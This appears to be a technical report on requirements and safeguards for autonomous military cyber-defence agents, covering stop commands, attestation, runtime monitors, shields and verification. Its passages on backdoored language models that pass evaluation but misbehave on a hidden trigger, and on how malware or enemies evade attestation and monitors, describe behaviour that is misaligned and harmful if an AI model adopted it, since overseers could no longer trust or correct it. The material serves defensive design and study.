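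**Independence versus the ability to be stopped.** The agent must be able to work without a controller but still accept a controller's orders. A signed stop command is a simple way to stop it, but the command works only when there is a link, and anyone who steals the key could switch off every agent. Permission that expires unless headquarters renews it, for example every 72 hours, limits how long a faulty agent can act freely, but an enemy could disarm the agents by jamming the radio for three days. A physical switch on the vehicle is hard to misuse from a distance but useless when nobody is nearby. The authority could combine the signed command with expiring permission, and let expiry block only irreversible actions. The agent could then still detect and quarantine malware, so the enemy would gain less from jamming. The requirement also has to define "stop", because an agent that halts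 halfway through repairing the steering software may leave the vehicle unable to move. The definition could require the agent to finish or reverse its current action within a minute and then only observe.

These choices also affect one another. If the vehicles keep radio silence for five days, a 72-hour permission will run out on the fourth day, and headquarters will not have approved any lessons in the meantime.

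### Requirements on how the agent decides

Nearly everything in the table concerns what the agent does. Sifakis calls such properties behavioural, because an observer can judge them from inputs and outputs. He argues that trustworthiness also depends on cognitive properties, meaning how the agent uses its knowledge to decide. A self-driving car that runs a red light may not know the rule, or may know it and accept the risk because of other priorities. Similarly, if a cyber-defence agent deletes the steering program because it mistook it for malware, engineers need to improve detection, but if it recognised the program and deleted it anyway, the fault is in its goals or how it weighs them.

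Sifakis shows how logical formulas could express such properties. An agent x does not act responsibly if:

does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬right(x, do(x, a), N))

In words, x performs action a while knowing that its norms, N, do not permit a. A specification could forbid this. Testers would then need to see what the agent knew at the time, so Sifakis proposes an architecture with an explicit knowledge base of the agent's state, goals, norms and values. He concedes that current AI systems do not give testers this access, and that validating cognitive properties may be impossible at present.

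His formula for dishonesty, which covers any agent that asserts something it knows to be false, needs changing before it can apply to a cyber-defence agent. Kott and colleagues want such an agent to deceive malware with a decoy password file, which is roughly the same as knowingly asserting something false. The requirement should therefore name the recipient: the agent must never tell an authorised controller anything that its own records contradict. Testers can check this by staging incidents and comparing the agent's reports with its records.

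A readable knowledge base would not show why an agent acts as it does if a neural network chose the actions and made little use of it. Testers could check whether the entries affect the agent's choices by changing one at a time. Changing only "parked" to "moving" should make the agent postpone a restart, while changing only the vehicle's serial number should not affect its choice. Sifakis might object that this is still a behavioural test, and it covers only the cases that testers try. But a supplier could meet this requirement with today's systems.

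Requirements about an agent's knowledge cannot replace requirements about its behaviour. An agent might delete a vehicle's steering program because an enemy planted a false record. Under Sifakis's formula, the agent is not irresponsible, since it did not know that the action was forbidden, but the vehicle is still stuck.

A system that passes the hardest tests may still fail easier ones, although engineers often assume it will pass them. Sifakis reports that in simulated tests, autopilots that handled a difficult traffic situation could fail after testers removed some of the other vehicles. If cyber-defence agents behave similarly, a requirement to test them only against the most sophisticated malware could miss failures against simple malware.

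### What military experts ask of an autonomous teammate

Users and architects may value different things. For *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) invited 13 employees of their own company, Sonalysts, to take a survey, and 12 did. All had military backgrounds and command-and-control experience. They rated 11 statements about autonomous teammates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

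Notifying teammates of progress and changes had the highest average score, 4.67. Accepting guidance as conditions and priorities change scored 4.50. Four abilities scored 4.25: following a chain of command, acknowledging input from teammates, reporting the agent's own status accurately, and warning teammates about conditions in which the agent is likely to fail. Making human and machine roles interchangeable had the lowest score, 2.50, and eight of the 12 opposed it.

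These scores are weak evidence for a specification. The experts were rating features of a simulated environment for research, and they had little or no experience with autonomous agents. With 12 respondents, the gap between 4.67 and 4.25 amounts to five people choosing one point higher, so ranking the requirements by score would be unwise. None of the 11 statements concerned an enemy who tampers with the agent.

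The results suggest that people with command experience want an agent that reports and takes direction, and that they may need persuading to accept long silences for the sake of stealth. The second-highest item covers guidance from teammates "human or non-human". Following such guidance is sensible when every teammate is friendly, but it would be dangerous on the supply mission if one of the seven agents were compromised.

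### Common faults in specifications

Vague words are the easiest fault to find in a requirement. The second phase of the roadmap by Kott and colleagues calls for an agent that needs only "a few" attempts at learning to restore "acceptable" performance after a "significant" change in the malware. Such wording does little harm in a research plan, but in a contract it can lead two test teams to reach different verdicts on the same results.

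Absolute wording can be just as hard to use. The architecture's security appendix calls for the information agents share to be accurate and reliable regardless of the threat conditions. No finite set of tests can show that, so a supplier will probably test against a narrower threat without saying so. A test plan in which no attack has a realistic chance of succeeding is a sign that this has happened.

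Some specifications contain only prohibitions. Testers can easily detect this by running a dummy agent that does nothing. If the agent passes, the specification lacks requirements for useful action.

A requirement may also be assigned to the wrong party, or to nobody. Kott and colleagues require that the agent can observe all relevant communications traffic, but that depends on how someone else built the vehicle. Engineers tend to discover the problem late, when they install the agent and it cannot read one of the internal networks. Kott and colleagues also leave other systems on the platform to detect abnormal physical behaviour. If nobody has specified those systems, a vehicle could swerve off the road while the agent correctly reports no malware.

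Requirements can also contradict each other without anyone noticing. Kott and colleagues want the agent to influence every computer it protects, including those in sensors and actuators, but permit destructive actions only on the computer where it resides. If malware reached a supply vehicle's brake controller and the vehicle's only agent resided on another computer, the agent would have to break the second rule to delete the malware.

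## Protecting the agent's software, model and keys against tampering

An attacker can alter a cyber-defence agent before it reaches the field, while the supplier assembles the code, someone trains the model, or a technician loads both onto a vehicle. Protection therefore has to start with the supplier and last until the thirtieth day of the mission. It must meet the first integrity requirement, which sets limits of 0.75% of attempts and ten seconds for an altered agent.

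### From the supplier to the vehicle

People first need a record of where everything in the agent came from. For ordinary code, this is the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components. An agent with a trained model also needs a record of who trained the model, from which earlier model, on which data, and with which version of the training code. These records help people trace the effects of tampering, though they cannot prevent it. If headquarters learns on day 10 that someone corrupted a public data set last spring, it can quickly look up whether the convoy's agents learned from it.

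The US Department of Defense has partly addressed this problem. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports on an instruction that the department's chief information officer signed on 31 August and that took effect on 8 September. It requires software projects to record the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software", and to keep this record with their other evidence about the software. A person must also review and approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions.

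The quoted wording clearly covers a model that helped to write the agent's code, but it may not cover the model that the agent runs in the field, which decides what to delete. A buyer can settle this by requiring the same record for that model in the contract. MeriTalk adds that, under the instruction, the department's components are to consider existing software before they develop or buy anything new. Reuse makes good records more valuable, because one corrupted piece of software could reach many systems.

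After approving a release, the authority must make any later change to it detectable. It computes a hash of the package, a short value that changes if anyone alters even one bit, and signs the hash with a private key. The vehicle holds the matching public key and rejects any package whose signature is wrong. Infected maintenance equipment, as in the example from Kott and colleagues, could still pass malware to other systems on the vehicle, but could not install an altered agent through the normal update process.

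The signed package should include the model, the rules of engagement and the settings, because an attacker who can rewrite the agent's goals doesn't need to change its code. The package should also include a version number that can only increase, so that an attacker can't reinstall an old release that has a valid signature and a known flaw. A thief could use the signing key to issue releases to all seven vehicles, so the authority should keep the key on a computer with no network connection and require two people to use it.

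### Measuring the software at start-up

A signature check gives little protection if malware controls the program that performs it. Checking has to start with a component that nothing else on the vehicle can check. This is the root of trust, a small piece of hardware that everyone assumes is sound. Kott and colleagues want one for every agent and give as an example the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip with its own registers, key storage and random-number generator. Cost is no obstacle, since *ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a design for checking large numbers of small networked devices, puts the bulk price of such a chip at 20 to 80 US cents.

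Software cannot write a value of its choice into the chip's measurement registers. Apart from resetting a register, it can only extend it:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

H is the hash function, the measurement is the hash of the component being checked, and ‖ means that the chip joins the two values end to end. Suppose that the register starts at 0 and that the vehicle's computer starts in three steps:

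1. Fixed start-up code measures the boot loader, the program that loads the operating system. The register becomes r₁ = H(0 ‖ m₁).
2. The boot loader measures the operating system before starting it, which gives r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ m₂).
3. The operating system measures the agent's package before starting it, which gives r₃ = H(r₂ ‖ m₃).

If an attacker has altered the operating system, m₂ changes, and so do r₂ and r₃. The altered system could falsely report the approved m₃ in step 3, but r₂ is already wrong by then, and the attacker has no practical way to find a value that would bring the register back to the approved r₃. Each component measures the next one before handing over control, so malware runs too late to remove its own measurement.

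The chip can withhold the agent's keys from an altered agent, although measurement alone does not stop that agent from running. In sealing, the chip encrypts a secret and later releases it only if the registers hold the values chosen when it was sealed. If the authority seals the agent's keys to r₃, an altered system may start, but it cannot sign reports as the real agent. Keys stored outside the chip stay encrypted under a parent key, and the key at the top of this hierarchy never leaves the chip.

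Sealing also makes legitimate changes harder. An approved update changes r₃, so technicians must seal the keys to the new value in advance, or an untampered agent will lose access to its keys. For the same reason, an agent that learns must store what it learns outside the measured package.

Malware that takes over the agent after a clean start may leave the registers unchanged. It cannot read a key that stays inside the chip, but it may be able to misuse the key by having the chip sign a false report.

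### Checking a vehicle from a distance

Attestation is a procedure by which a device proves to another what software it is running. Headquarters can use it to find out what a vehicle loaded. Headquarters sends a fresh random number, called a challenge. The chip signs the challenge together with r₃ and returns both with the signature. Headquarters checks the signature, confirms that the challenge is the one it just sent, and compares r₃ with its list of approved values.

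Without a fresh challenge, malware could record a good reply on day 2 and send it again on day 16. Headquarters also has to know that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM. The manufacturer gives each TPM a unique key, and a certification authority uses that key to vouch for the one that signs the replies. The military therefore relies on both the manufacturer and the certification authority.

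Some designs replace the signature with a faster calculation based on a secret key shared by the vehicle and whoever checks it. This is reasonable if only headquarters checks the vehicles. But if the vehicles check one another, each must hold the others' secret keys, so an enemy who captured one vehicle could forge replies from all the rest.

### Intrusions between checks

The value r₃ describes the software at start-up. If the fourth vehicle last restarted on day 1, a perfect attestation on day 16 shows only what it loaded on day 1. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that a TPM does not protect against later attacks and call for new techniques to check each part of the agent while it runs.

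Measuring the software again at regular intervals can miss most short intrusions. If an intrusion lasts 10 minutes and begins at a random time, an hourly check has a one in six chance of catching it. After four such intrusions, the chance that headquarters has caught at least one is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%. An attacker who knows the schedule can avoid detection by starting just after each check, so the checks should come at unpredictable times. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (Frolikov, Prapty and Kim, 2025) describes malware that infects a device and restores the original software before the next check. TOCTOU stands for "time of check to time of use".

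The ten-second limit rules out hourly checks. Hsu and colleagues measured 529 milliseconds for one attestation on a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, with a TPM attached. One attestation every ten seconds would take about 5% of the time. If the processor were busy throughout each attestation, that would use more than half of the 10% that the requirements allow the agent.

Hsu and colleagues instead suggest running a full attestation every 30 to 60 minutes and having the device read its own registers every 2 to 5 seconds in between. They argue that the registers will reveal an attack that changes the device's configuration. But a register changes only if something measures the new software and extends the register, and malware that injects code directly into working memory may avoid being measured. Measuring the memory again would take longer than reading the registers. At 500 megabytes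 per second, a computer would need eight seconds to hash a 4-gigabyte model.

Frolikov and colleagues avoid hashing the whole memory by using hardware that records when the program memory last changed, in a place that no software can alter. The device attests the time of that change instead of the memory's contents. Malware can restore the original program but not the original time, so even a brief intrusion can be detected. A complete check takes about 43 milliseconds on a microcontroller running at 8 MHz, whereas hashing just 4 kilobytes takes such a chip about 450 milliseconds.

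This would suit the vehicles well, but it is designed for chips that typically have at most 64 kilobytes of memory and a program that changes only through updates. An agent's computer would need a much larger version that protects the program and the model but lets the agent change its working memory.

### Checking how the program runs

Attackers can subvert a program without changing its code. They corrupt the jumps between its parts, so that approved instructions run in the wrong sequence or the program skips a step, such as checking the signature on a command. Lengert, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2026) explain in *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* that standard attestation misses such attacks because the approved instructions in memory are unchanged. Runtime attestation can catch them. A protected part of the device logs the program's jumps and signs the log, and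 a verifier compares it with the paths the program should be able to take.

A compromised device could withhold the log. Some designs therefore use hardware that forces the device to send the log and pauses the program until the verifier confirms receipt, which wastes a lot of time. Lengert and colleagues split the log into two halves, so that the program can fill one while the hardware sends the other. They tested this on a microcontroller with four small applications, including a medical syringe pump and the motor control of a rover, and assumed a 100-millisecond round trip to the verifier. Compared with runtime attestation that does not guarantee delivery, their design increased run time by 15.5% to 22.6% with a 4-kilobyte log and by 24.8% to 41.3% with a 2-kilobyte log. The earlier design increased it by 48.9% to 70.9%. The increases would be larger relative to an unprotected program.

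A more serious problem for the convoy is that the program stops and waits if both halves of the log fill up before the verifier responds. An enemy could therefore stop the agent by jamming the radio. To prevent this, the verifier would have to travel on the vehicle, perhaps as a small separate computer that stores the logs until headquarters can review them. But an attacker who also took over that computer could approve any log.

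The overhead of monitoring also depends on the kind of program. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) found the largest overheads in programs that jump often, such as a Python interpreter and a chess engine, and small ones in numerical programs. Monitoring might therefore slow an agent's planning component much more than its neural network. However, most neural networks run through nearly the same instructions whatever numbers the model contains, so this monitoring would reveal little about tampering with those numbers, which need a separate check.

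Many of the faster designs need custom chips. *RunPBA* (2025) instead uses security features already built into some commercial microcontrollers, which would be easier to buy for a fleet of vehicles.

### Checking all the vehicles together

Headquarters can draw the wrong conclusion even if every check is correct. Suppose the first vehicle passes at 12:00, malware takes it over at 12:05, and the second vehicle passes at 12:10. Headquarters now believes that both are sound. Malware could also move from the second vehicle to the first between the two checks, and neither check would detect it. Frolikov and colleagues address this by having all devices measure themselves at the same time. Devices without accurate clocks use their position in the network to work out how long to wait before measuring.

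Group attestation also reduces the number of messages. In many schemes the devices form a tree, and each device combines its own reply with those from the devices below it before passing them up. Hsu and colleagues estimate that 100,000 devices could complete an attestation in 1.7 to 3.2 seconds, depending on the shape of the tree. Frolikov and colleagues modelled groups of 10 to 1,000,000 devices, and their method took 343 milliseconds when every device had a direct link to the verifier. Both teams simulated these groups using timings from real hardware. The largest physical group in either study had three circuit boards, which Frolikov and colleagues connected to a laptop.

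Checking the convoy's seven vehicles one after another, at 529 milliseconds each, would take less than four seconds plus transmission time, so speed hardly matters. Contact is the bigger problem, because Frolikov and colleagues assume that a path always exists between the verifier and every device. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes a scheme that may fit the convoy better. Drones in a swarm share their attestation results and agree on a combined result, so a verifier can get the whole group's status from any one of them.

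Headquarters could then learn about all seven vehicles during a short contact with one, but it should require each vehicle's own signed reply because a compromised vehicle could otherwise vouch falsely for the others. Separate replies also show which vehicle failed, which Hsu and colleagues concede is difficult to tell when a combined report fails.

### When a vehicle is captured or out of contact

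Attestation is much weaker once the enemy has the hardware. Frolikov et al. and Lengert et al. both exclude physical attacks from their security claims. Tamper-resistant chips make it harder to extract keys, but an enemy with a well-equipped laboratory and plenty of time may still succeed. Each vehicle should therefore have its own keys, so that one capture exposes only one identity, and the other vehicles should stop accepting those keys once they learn of the loss. The vehicle could also erase its keys when someone opens the computer's case. Keys that several agents share need further rules.

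Other vehicles may notice a capture when the captured vehicle goes silent. In one older scheme that Hsu and colleagues describe, neighbouring devices regularly exchange short "heartbeat" messages and report any device that misses its deadline. The idea is that an attacker needs time to open a device and will probably have to take it offline. But a vehicle may also go silent because of jamming, a broken antenna or ordered radio silence, so a short deadline would exclude many vehicles that had not been captured. Lengthening the deadline would give the enemy more time to tamper with a captured vehicle before it is reported.

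On the supply mission, the other vehicles might stop acting on a vehicle's messages after an unexplained hour of silence. If it returned and passed attestation, they could accept its warnings again, but not its requests for irreversible actions until a person had inspected it. Passing attestation after a long absence is only weak evidence that the vehicle has not been tampered with, since the enemy may have copied its key in the meantime. If the commander accepts the risk of detection, short-range links between the vehicles might carry the heartbeats during planned radio silence.

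Attestation is also of little use to a vehicle operating alone, because nobody is there to receive the result. If the measured software no longer matches the approved values, the vehicle's own hardware should therefore cut off the agent's access to its keys and put the agent into fail-safe mode without waiting for headquarters.

### Flaws in an approved model

Attestation can show that the model on the vehicle is the one the authority approved, but not that the authority was right to approve it. The approved model may still behave wrongly because of a mistake in training or because someone planted the behaviour deliberately.

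*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes language models that behave helpfully during evaluation and turn harmful in a particular context, for example when their instructions mention a certain year. Such models pass standard safety tests because the testers do not know which context to try. A cyber-defence agent might similarly recognise all the malware in its tests but ignore one type that the enemy is saving for the convoy. Even testing it with 400 varied attacks would probably not reveal this. Engineers also cannot find the problem by reading the model like code, because it consists of a vast set of numbers.

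Researchers have made some progress in detecting planted behaviour. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compares the meaning of a model's answers with a normal baseline, and reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms on one model already known to contain planted behaviour. Every error was therefore a miss, and if half of the answers in the test showed the planted behaviour, the method missed 15% of them. The method examines the model's output, so it can only raise the alarm once the behaviour has appeared. On a vehicle, that might be after the agent has chosen to delete something.

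An inspector would prefer to find a hidden trigger before the agent departs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that searches for inputs related to the trigger. In one test, a planted model misbehaved whenever a prompt began with a marker containing the word "deployment", and the method ranked phrases about deployment highest. In another, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method suggested role play as an archaic character. None of the suggested inputs set off the planted behaviour in either model. An inspector would have gained a useful lead but would still have had to recognise it among the other suggestions, which is much easier for someone who already knows the trigger.

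These results are encouraging, but they come from language models that researchers already knew to be compromised. An agent that examines network traffic may use a different kind of model, and an enemy can study the published methods and try to evade them. A clean result is therefore useful, but not enough to justify accepting a model.

The authority can lower the risk by controlling access to the training data and by having a second team train another model from separate sources. If the two models disagree about a piece of malware, engineers have a specific case to investigate. For the most dangerous actions, though, the authority needs protection that works even if the model is compromised.

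## Limiting what the agent may decide and do

A flawed or compromised model does less damage if limits outside it can block its dangerous commands. Those limits must still let the agent act when delay would be worse, so their designers first need to know how a sound agent would choose.

### Acting, waiting and doing nothing

Engineers can put numbers on the balance that Kott describes between acting and not acting. Suppose that the agent on the third supply vehicle suspects malware on the navigation computer. Quarantining that computer, which here means cutting it off from the vehicle's other systems, has a 0.2 chance of causing 80 units of harm. Real malware, if left alone, would cause 100. If p is the probability that the malware is real, then:

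expected cost of quarantine = 0.2 × 80 = 16

expected cost of doing nothing = 100p

The agent should quarantine the computer when 100p is greater than 16, which means when p exceeds 0.16. These figures justify quarantine at that threshold even though the agent will be wrong about five times in six. If quarantine stopped the malware only half the time, it would save 50 units on average instead of 100, and the threshold would rise to 0.32. With the original saving of 100 units, the threshold would be 0.48 on a mountain road, where losing navigation might cause the 80 units of harm with a probability of 0.6.

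The agent can also wait. For example, a five-minute scan might settle the question, but real malware would do 10 units of harm during the scan. Waiting would then lead to 10 + 16 = 26 units of harm if the malware is real and none if it is not, or 26p on average. This is less harm than immediate quarantine causes as long as p is below about 0.62. At p = 0.3, the expected harm is 30 units from doing nothing, 16 from quarantine and 7.8 from waiting. Real scans make mistakes, but an agent that never considers waiting will quarantine too often.

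When there is no time for any of this, Kott expects the agent to fall back on simple "condition-action" rules, such as cutting off any program that sends unauthorised brake commands. These rules don't weigh an action's drawbacks, so fixed limits have to apply to them too.

### When the enemy supplies the evidence

An enemy can exploit the calculation without touching the agent. Say that 2% of navigation computers are infected, and that a certain pattern of network traffic appears on 90% of infected computers and 3% of healthy ones. When the agent sees the pattern, it calculates:

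p = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 0.38

This is well above 0.16, so the agent quarantines the computer. Malware on the radio computer could therefore make the agent disable its own vehicle by sending traffic that seems to come from a healthy navigation computer.

The error is in the 3%, which applies to healthy computers that nobody is trying to make look infected. If the enemy fakes the pattern on 30% of healthy computers, p is about 0.06 and the agent should leave the computer alone. But an agent that discounts the pattern will also ignore real infections, and nobody knows before the mission how often the enemy will fake it.

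A simulation suggests that diversions can work. Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026), in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, trained attackers against existing defenders on a simulated network of 13 machines. Both sides used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The attacker tried to disrupt one critical server. With its original actions, it never succeeded against a defender called KEEP. When the researchers also let it flood machines with traffic, partly to distract the defender, it disrupted the server 43% of the time. Flooding did not help against another defender, CardiffUni, where the attacker succeeded 61% of the time with flooding and 66% without it. The experiment also does not separate distraction from the other effects of flooding.

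Fixed limits help because they can depend on a few facts that are hard to fake. The authority might forbid the agent to quarantine navigation while the vehicle is moving, or to quarantine both of two navigation computers at once. It should also consider the convoy as a whole, because if all seven agents see the same false evidence, each may accept an expected loss of 16 units, although the loss from stopping the entire convoy could be far more than seven times that. The authority could give each vehicle a different waiting time before it may quarantine navigation. This works even when the agents cannot communicate.

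However, an enemy who learns the limits can exploit them. For example, malware could attack navigation only while the vehicle is moving, when the agent's response would be weaker.

### Rules of engagement that a program can check

For a machine, a rule of engagement has to be a condition that is either true or false. A rule for deleting a file f might be:

permit(delete, f) only if f ∉ protected ∧ speed = 0 ∧ backup(f) ∧ host(f) = own computer

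The agent may delete a file only if it is not on the protected list, the vehicle is stationary, a backup exists and the file is on the agent's own computer. The last condition is the limit that Kott and colleagues set. A small separate program checks each command and refuses it if any condition is false or unknown.

The checker can guarantee that no forbidden delete command takes effect if every command goes through it and the facts it relies on are true. Malware could violate either condition, for example by faking the speed reading. Engineers can make that reading harder to fake by wiring a wheel sensor directly to the checker.

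A rule may also be too narrow. An agent barred from deleting the steering software could still rename it, fill the disk it needs or shut down a service it depends on. The authority should therefore require that the steering software stay unchanged and keep running. The operating system can enforce part of this by denying the agent permission to change the software's files.

Several sensible rules can together forbid every useful response. If the rules depend on ten yes-or-no facts, there are only 1,024 combinations, so a program can list every case in which the agent has no permitted action, and the authority can decide in advance what should happen. Proportionality cannot be reduced to such facts, so people have to judge it first and give the agent only the result.

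### A runtime monitor with a simple fallback

Whether a command is harmless or dangerous can depend on what happens next. The Simplex design, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), deals with this by pairing a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can check thoroughly. A runtime monitor lets the complex controller run until the system approaches a limit, then switches to the simple one.

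Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) recommends this design for aircraft with learned components. Engineers normally trace each piece of code to a requirement, but they cannot do so for a learned component, because its behaviour comes from training. The component may still behave unexpectedly, but a monitor should prevent that behaviour from endangering the aircraft.

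The monitor must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still work. Suppose the agent restarts the navigation computer while the vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second, and the fallback is to brake. If the monitor needs half a second to react and the vehicle then slows by 4 metres per second every second, the vehicle travels 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 metres before it stops. The monitor must therefore step in while at least that much clear road remains. On a wet road that halves the braking, the vehicle needs 30 metres, so a monitor set for dry roads would switch too late.

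The guarantee thus depends on correct measurements, a realistic model of the vehicle, a fallback that works and a monitor that malware cannot alter. The monitor should at least run separately from the agent. Ancel (2024) describes a NASA flight-test design in which the safety functions run independently of the unassured autopilot.

In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to inspect a spacecraft and tested them on drones that imitated spacecraft motion, while a monitor enforced limits on position and velocity. Earlier NASA flights show why a monitor is useful. Between 2006 and 2008, the agency tested neural networks that adapted to damage and faults in flight. *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (2022) reports, as one lesson, that such controllers could behave unpredictably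 in unexpected conditions.

A monitor on a supply vehicle can check that one navigation computer is working, but it cannot check in the same way that the agent has removed the malware, because the presence of malware is harder to measure than position or velocity. The monitor is therefore better at preventing the agent from breaking the vehicle than at making sure that the agent defends it.

### Shields and other action filters

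A shield checks the actions of an agent trained by reinforcement learning and blocks those that could lead to a forbidden state. It can remove unsafe actions from the agent's options or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) showed how to compute a shield automatically from a safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings.

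For example, a vehicle may have two navigation computers, A and B, at least one of which must always work. Letting the agent quarantine A whenever B is working would be unsafe if A takes ten minutes to restore, because malware could disable B in the meantime. The program that computes the shield starts from the forbidden state, in which neither computer works, and traces backwards to find every state from which the enemy could force the vehicle into it. In one of these states, A is quarantined and B is still connected to the network, so the shield blocks the quarantine of A until the agent has disconnected B.

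If the model covers everything the enemy can do, and the shield has correct information about the state, the vehicle will never lose both computers. The guarantee fails if malware is already on B. Engineers could instead assume that the enemy can disable any computer at any time, but then no state is safe and the shield has no acceptable action to offer. They may be tempted to assume a weaker enemy so that the agent can work again, but the guarantee would then cover only that enemy.

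The number of states is another obstacle. The simulated network has 13 machines with up to 16 states each, which gives up to 16¹³ (about 4.5 quadrillion) combinations. Many never occur, but engineers will usually still have to simplify the model, and an attack may depend on a detail they left out.

The most thorough recent flight test was of a close relative of the shield. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, fitted a filter called Guardrails to a modified F-16. The filter predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and calculates a safety margin h. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

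command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−β·max(0, h))

The constant β sets how sharply the filter reacts. With β = 1, the backup's weight is 5% at h = 3, 37% at h = 1 and 100% at the boundary, where h = 0. The pilot therefore keeps nearly full control when the margin is large.

In September 2024 the team completed 14 test points in five flights, with limits on altitude, position and g-force. A human pilot tried to break the limits. In one test the pilot pushed towards a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them.

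Singletary and colleagues report success at every test point, but in the g-force test the aircraft exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The filter's commands stayed within the limit, and the simplified model predicted that the aircraft would too, but the real aircraft responded with a delay and overshot. The mathematical guarantee applies only to the model, which also treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind, so engineers need to set the limit some distance from real danger.

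A cyber-defence agent cannot blend its actions in this way, because an action such as deleting a program cannot be partly carried out. Its filter has to allow, refuse or replace each action. The test also used a human pilot rather than a learned controller, although a pilot who tries to break the limits is a demanding substitute.

### Behaviour trees

Designers can make part of the agent's decision-making readable by arranging it as a behaviour tree. Each end point of the tree is either a condition to check or an action to take, and returns "success", "failure" or "running". A "sequence" node runs its branches in order and stops if one fails, while a "fallback" node tries them in order until one succeeds.

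A sequence on a supply vehicle might be "malware confirmed", "vehicle stationary", "backup present", "restore the computer". An inspector can see that this sequence will not begin the restore unless all three conditions hold, but must also check that no other branch leads to the same action. The vehicle may start moving during the restore. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) describes an agent that starts again from the top of the tree at every time step, so it can notice the change. But abandoning a half-finished restore may be worse than completing it, so the designers have to decide which the agent should do.

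Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees*, built such an agent for the same simulated network of 13 machines. A program generated many trees and kept the best, which scored the same as a tree made by an expert. The researchers then added neural networks that choose the type of response and recognise the attacker's strategy.

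In tests, the agent faced an attacker that first explores the network and then, after 10 to 30 time steps, heads straight for the critical server. The score falls with every machine the attacker holds, so values closer to zero are better. Over 1,000 runs, the agent averaged −19.56, compared with −32.03 for CardiffUni, which identifies the attacker's strategy only at the start. A version told exactly when the attacker switched strategy scored −17.84. Against attackers that never switched, the agent did slightly worse than CardiffUni.

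These scores measure how well the agent defends, not whether the tree keeps it within limits. None of the tree's four conditions forbids a dangerous action. Three check which type of response a neural network has chosen, and the fourth checks whether the strategy needs to change. The tree shows inspectors that the agent chose to restore a server, but not why the network made that choice. To limit the agent, designers would have to add conditions such as "vehicle stationary".

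The same group later added a monitor for unfamiliar situations. Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, recorded about a million changes of network state for each of two attackers. If the agent meets a change that is too rare in these records, it restores the affected machine to a safe state. The number of alarms depended heavily on the rarity threshold. When the monitor flagged only changes absent from the records, it raised an alarm in 15 of 1,000 runs against one attacker and 1 of 1,000 against the other. With a threshold of 0.00001, it raised an alarm in all 1,000 runs against the first attacker and 782 against the second.

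The monitor promptly detected a switch to an unfamiliar attack strategy, but it then kept raising alarms because nearly everything was now unfamiliar. An enemy could exploit this by deliberately behaving oddly to make the agent keep restoring healthy machines. The researchers want human experts to take over in unfamiliar situations, but the convoy may be unable to contact any.

All of these tests used scripted attackers, which may make a defender look better than it is. CardiffUni and KEEP both kept the scripted attackers from ever reaching the critical server. But in a 2026 study, Potteiger and colleagues trained an attacker against CardiffUni, and that attacker disrupted the server 66% of the time without any new actions. KEEP lost the server 71% of the time to an attacker whose break-ins it had a 10% chance of noticing, down from 95%. The team then retrained KEEP against the new attackers,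 which cut their success rate to between 0 and 8%. However, KEEP was tested on the same attackers it had just trained against, so a new attacker may do better.

### What a proof about a neural network covers

Testing can only sample a network's possible inputs. In formal verification, a program either proves that no input in a stated range produces a forbidden output or finds one that does. For example, if a single unit outputs max(0, 2x − y), and x and y each lie between 0 and 1, its output must lie between 0 and 2. This proves that none of the infinitely many inputs in that range can produce an output of 3.

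Larger networks are harder to verify because each unit can be active or inactive, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Verification tools calculate bounds for many combinations at once and split the problem where the bounds are too loose. *Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of networks with 300 units and five inputs, built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. These networks became a standard test for verification tools. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) argues that such networks cannot be certified for aircraft without exhaustive verification.

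How large a network can be verified depends on the claim. The 2023 international competition for verification tools, VNN-COMP, included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but the claims concerned small changes to particular images. Proving something about every possible input is much harder. The networks that choose responses in the behaviour-tree agent have a single layer of 64 units, so a useful proof may well be possible. A language model with billions of parameters is far larger than the networks for which these tools have produced such proofs.

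Engineers might prove that the agent's network never chooses to restore the navigation computer when its input shows a moving vehicle. The agent could still restore it while the vehicle is moving if malware makes the input show a parked one. The proof also covers only one decision at a time, and a series of acceptable decisions can leave the vehicle stranded. Learning during the mission can make both the proof and earlier test results out of date. A proof can remove one cause of failure, but a mission also depends on the sensors, the other software, the vehicle and the enemy.

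### Stop commands and fail-safe modes

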